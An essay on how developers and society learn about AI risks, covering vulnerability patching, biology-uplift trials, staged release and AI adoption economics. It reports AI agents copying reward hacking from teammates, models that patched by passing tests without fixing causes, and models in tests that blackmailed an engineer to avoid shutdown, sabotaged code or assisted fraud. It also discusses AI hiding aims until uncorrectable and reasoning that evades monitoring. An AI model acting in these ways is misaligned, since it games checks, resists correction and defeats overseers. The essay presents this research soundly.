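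People took a decade to find the cause of the General Motors ignition switch failures. With software vulnerabilities, a model can identify the faulty code before anyone is hurt, and the delay comes afterwards, while people check the report, write a patch and install it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

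AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom blocked every known attack route without changing how the program behaved, and sometimes they added code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary flaws. But hasty automatic patching could raise k, the number of new faults each repair introduces.

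Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will soon give maintainers less time to fix flaws before they are made public. For reports sent from January 2027, the usual deadline for serious flaws falls from 90 days to 30. Less serious flaws get 45 days, and a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more. Earlier disclosure lets users protect themselves before attackers find the same flaw with similar models. But more flaws will become public before a patch exists unless maintainers work faster.

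### Biological misuse

If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, its developer could later block similar requests, but this would do nothing for the people already infected. A period without such attacks is also weak evidence of safety. If AI created a 1% chance of an attack each year, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 90% (0.99^10).

Anthropic therefore tests for dangerous abilities before release and compares the results with two thresholds. The lower threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one, help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning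 of a sudden jump in ability.

A developer can also measure how much AI helps people with the steps that come before an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or only the internet. The novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled stages in building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

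So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial also tested only novices and the models of mid-2025. Trials like this are still one of the few ways to learn about the danger without an attack, much as crash tests let engineers learn about a car's dangers without a crash on the road. Developers would have to repeat the trial often to keep up with new models, and newer ones were already in use by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026.

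### Cheating that spreads between agents

A car's defect stays in the cars built with it, but AI agents that work together can pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

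Many of the agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted. The results below come from several experiments, mostly with one OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
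| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Rejecting bad work is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

Some remedies worked better. When one agent in a team cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 teammates also cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Replacing the agents also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

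In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So this kind of failure is avoidable, at least on programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

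### Repairs that may not carry over

In tests published in 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would stop this in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training on cases like the test improved a model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better and reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and on stories about AIs behaving well also worked well.

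Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims and behaviour its developer wants, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some repairs carry over to different situations, while Lindsey described what usually happens. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reported a disappointing result. Two versions of a model, one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the other on documents about badly behaved AIs, scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. New kinds of misbehaviour have kept appearing. A year after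 the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Repeated release could even work against a repair. People tend to share the AI answers they like, and developers later train new models on text from the web. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) imitated this cycle by training a small model on its own correct solutions to planning puzzles. After five rounds, it solved about three times as many puzzles as before in two of the three sets and five times as many in the other. They proved that this process is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

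In ordinary use, the reward would be whatever makes people share an answer. Nobody chooses that reward, and it could conflict with safety training, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter from users' ratings. Corrêa and colleagues tested only planning, so they raised this conflict as a possibility but did not observe it.

### No second try

The most serious failure would be an AI system that worked against people and was capable enough to keep them from stopping it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity would not get a second try. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so a system may end up with aims that nobody chose. If it understood that people could still correct it, it would have reason to behave well until they no longer could.

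Developers would therefore gain all their experience from systems too weak to take control, but their methods would have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods failed then, nobody could fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the decisive attempt might have to succeed the first time, but pointed out that developers can still learn from failures before it. If abilities grow smoothly, as OpenAI and DeepMind expect, weaker systems should try similar misbehaviour, do it badly and get caught. OpenAI's long-running model kept trying to get past restrictions, which fits this expectation.

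In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a release policy based on the same idea. Developers would look for early warning signs in weaker models and give more people access as evidence of safety built up. But they accepted that even a restricted release could pose an extreme risk if the model was capable enough and badly aligned.

Early warnings also help only if people can recognise them. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead, but the methods for doing so are less mature. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will probably stop working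 once people cannot recognise such behaviour even when someone points it out, which means many of them could fail at the same time.

### Evidence that would settle it

One team can train a model to have a hidden aim and ask another team to find it. Because the answer is known, this test would be more useful than observing good behaviour, which cannot settle the dispute because a model waiting for a chance to act on a hidden aim would behave as well as an honest one. If investigators kept finding such aims as models became more capable, even in models that could detect they were being tested, that would support Christiano's reply. If they found fewer with each generation, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

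Developers could also predict how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training, before they train it, and publish the predictions with the results. Accurate predictions across several generations of models would be evidence that lessons from earlier models apply to later ones. A serious failure that had not appeared in a milder form in earlier models would be evidence against this.

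It also matters whether safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten, all three will miss about one in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if the same ability lets a model evade them all. Researchers could measure how often safeguards fail together by testing them on the models they had given hidden aims.

None of these tests can safely include a system that could take control, so developers will still have to extrapolate from systems that couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two kinds of system differ too much for that to work. A developer who disagrees should be able to say in advance which test results would make it stop.

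### Trial and error when harm is irreversible

Political scientists debated much the same problem in the 1980s. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky criticized the demand for "trial without error", which would forbid anything not yet proved safe. He argued that people cannot foresee most dangers, and that many small, separate trials give them knowledge and wealth that help them recover from surprises. His argument depends on each error being small enough for society to recover from it.

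In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse examined how the United States had handled dangers such as toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They concluded that ordinary trial and error works badly when an error could be catastrophic or its effects take a long time to appear. In such cases, they recommended starting with strict precautions, testing the risks deliberately instead of waiting for harm, and relaxing the precautions as evidence came in. Genetic engineering followed this course. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, and American officials set strict containment rules in 1976, then eased them once experience and tests suggested that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

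Economists have since built formal models of how fast to adopt AI:

| | Acemoglu and Lensman, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) | Gans, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| How society learns about harm | It learns as time passes, even if few people use the technology | It learns from use |
| Assumption about harm | A more productive technology can do more damage, and some industries cannot go back to the old one | Regulators can respond once a harm appears, and adoption may be reversible |
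| Result | Adopt slowly at first, then faster | Adopt sooner, especially if people can reverse the decision |

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity. Joshua Gans showed that such conclusions depend heavily on how society learns about harms, because waiting teaches nothing about a harm that only use reveals.

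A simple calculation shows where the two approaches part. Suppose a fault appears after an average of U hours of use, and each hour of use until then does an amount of harm h. If people use the product for x hours a day, the fault takes U/x days to appear, and the total harm is:

(U/x) × x × h = Uh

The x cancels, so a slower release delays the discovery without reducing the harm, which supports Gans. But if the repair takes another D days, it adds xDh of harm, which grows with use. Say U is a million hours and the repair takes two weeks. A release with a million hours of use a day exposes people to the fault for 15 million hours. With 10,000 hours a day, the total is 1.14 million, although the fault takes 100 days to appear instead of one. And if the first failure strikes all users at once, the loss is also proportional to x, which supports Acemoglu and Lensman.

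If a single failure could do unlimited damage, even a small release may be too large. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) proved that in their model neither detecting irreversible harm nor trying to reverse it can replace preventing it. Most of this result follows from their assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. If a developer or bank can delay the action, for example by holding a large payment for a day, detection becomes useful again. Nagaraj and Lee also showed that if many agents depend on the same AI model, adding agents does not dilute the risk, because one fault can affect them all.

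### Defenders first

Staged release is meant to allow learning from use while keeping x small. In cybersecurity, it can also give defenders a head start. For example, Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners early access to Mythos, which Mozilla used to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled how long such a head start should last. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each step has a fixed chance of succeeding each week, which depends on the AI model, so a step with a chance of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. The researchers put Mythos's weekly chances at 31% for finding a flaw and 26% for writing an exploit, so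 an attacker with Mythos needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about seven weeks. The same calculation for the defender, and for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, gives:

| AI model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

If the attacker and defender have the same AI model, the attacker on average finishes the exploit before the defender releases the patch, and the better AI model widens that lead. If only the defender has Mythos, the patch comes out after ten weeks and the exploit after twelve. The full model of patch and exploit timing also includes attackers who study a released patch to find the flaw.

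For Mythos, the best policy in the main version of the model was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks. Compared with releasing it to everyone at once, this cut attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. When the researchers varied the chances of success to reflect their uncertainty, giving defenders access first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials for each of four successive model upgrades.

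The general result is more trustworthy than the figure of 168 days. Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, to estimate the weekly chances from test results. They also set the penalty for delay themselves and considered no more than three flaws at a time. They assumed that the defender can see everything the attacker does and that no rival releases a similar model. In reality, the head start ends early if someone leaks access or an open-weight model catches up. By 2 November Glasswing had been running for 209 days, longer than the recommended period, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch. Early access does little for maintainers who lack the time to use it. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic combined Glasswing and another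 programme for defenders into three tiers of access.

In December 2026 developers went further and restricted access to research findings. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages, and had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

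The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for disclosing such discoveries carefully but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Secrecy gives defenders time only until someone else makes the same discovery, and replacing a widely used encryption method takes years. Even then, the new method cannot protect messages that an attacker copied earlier and can now decrypt.
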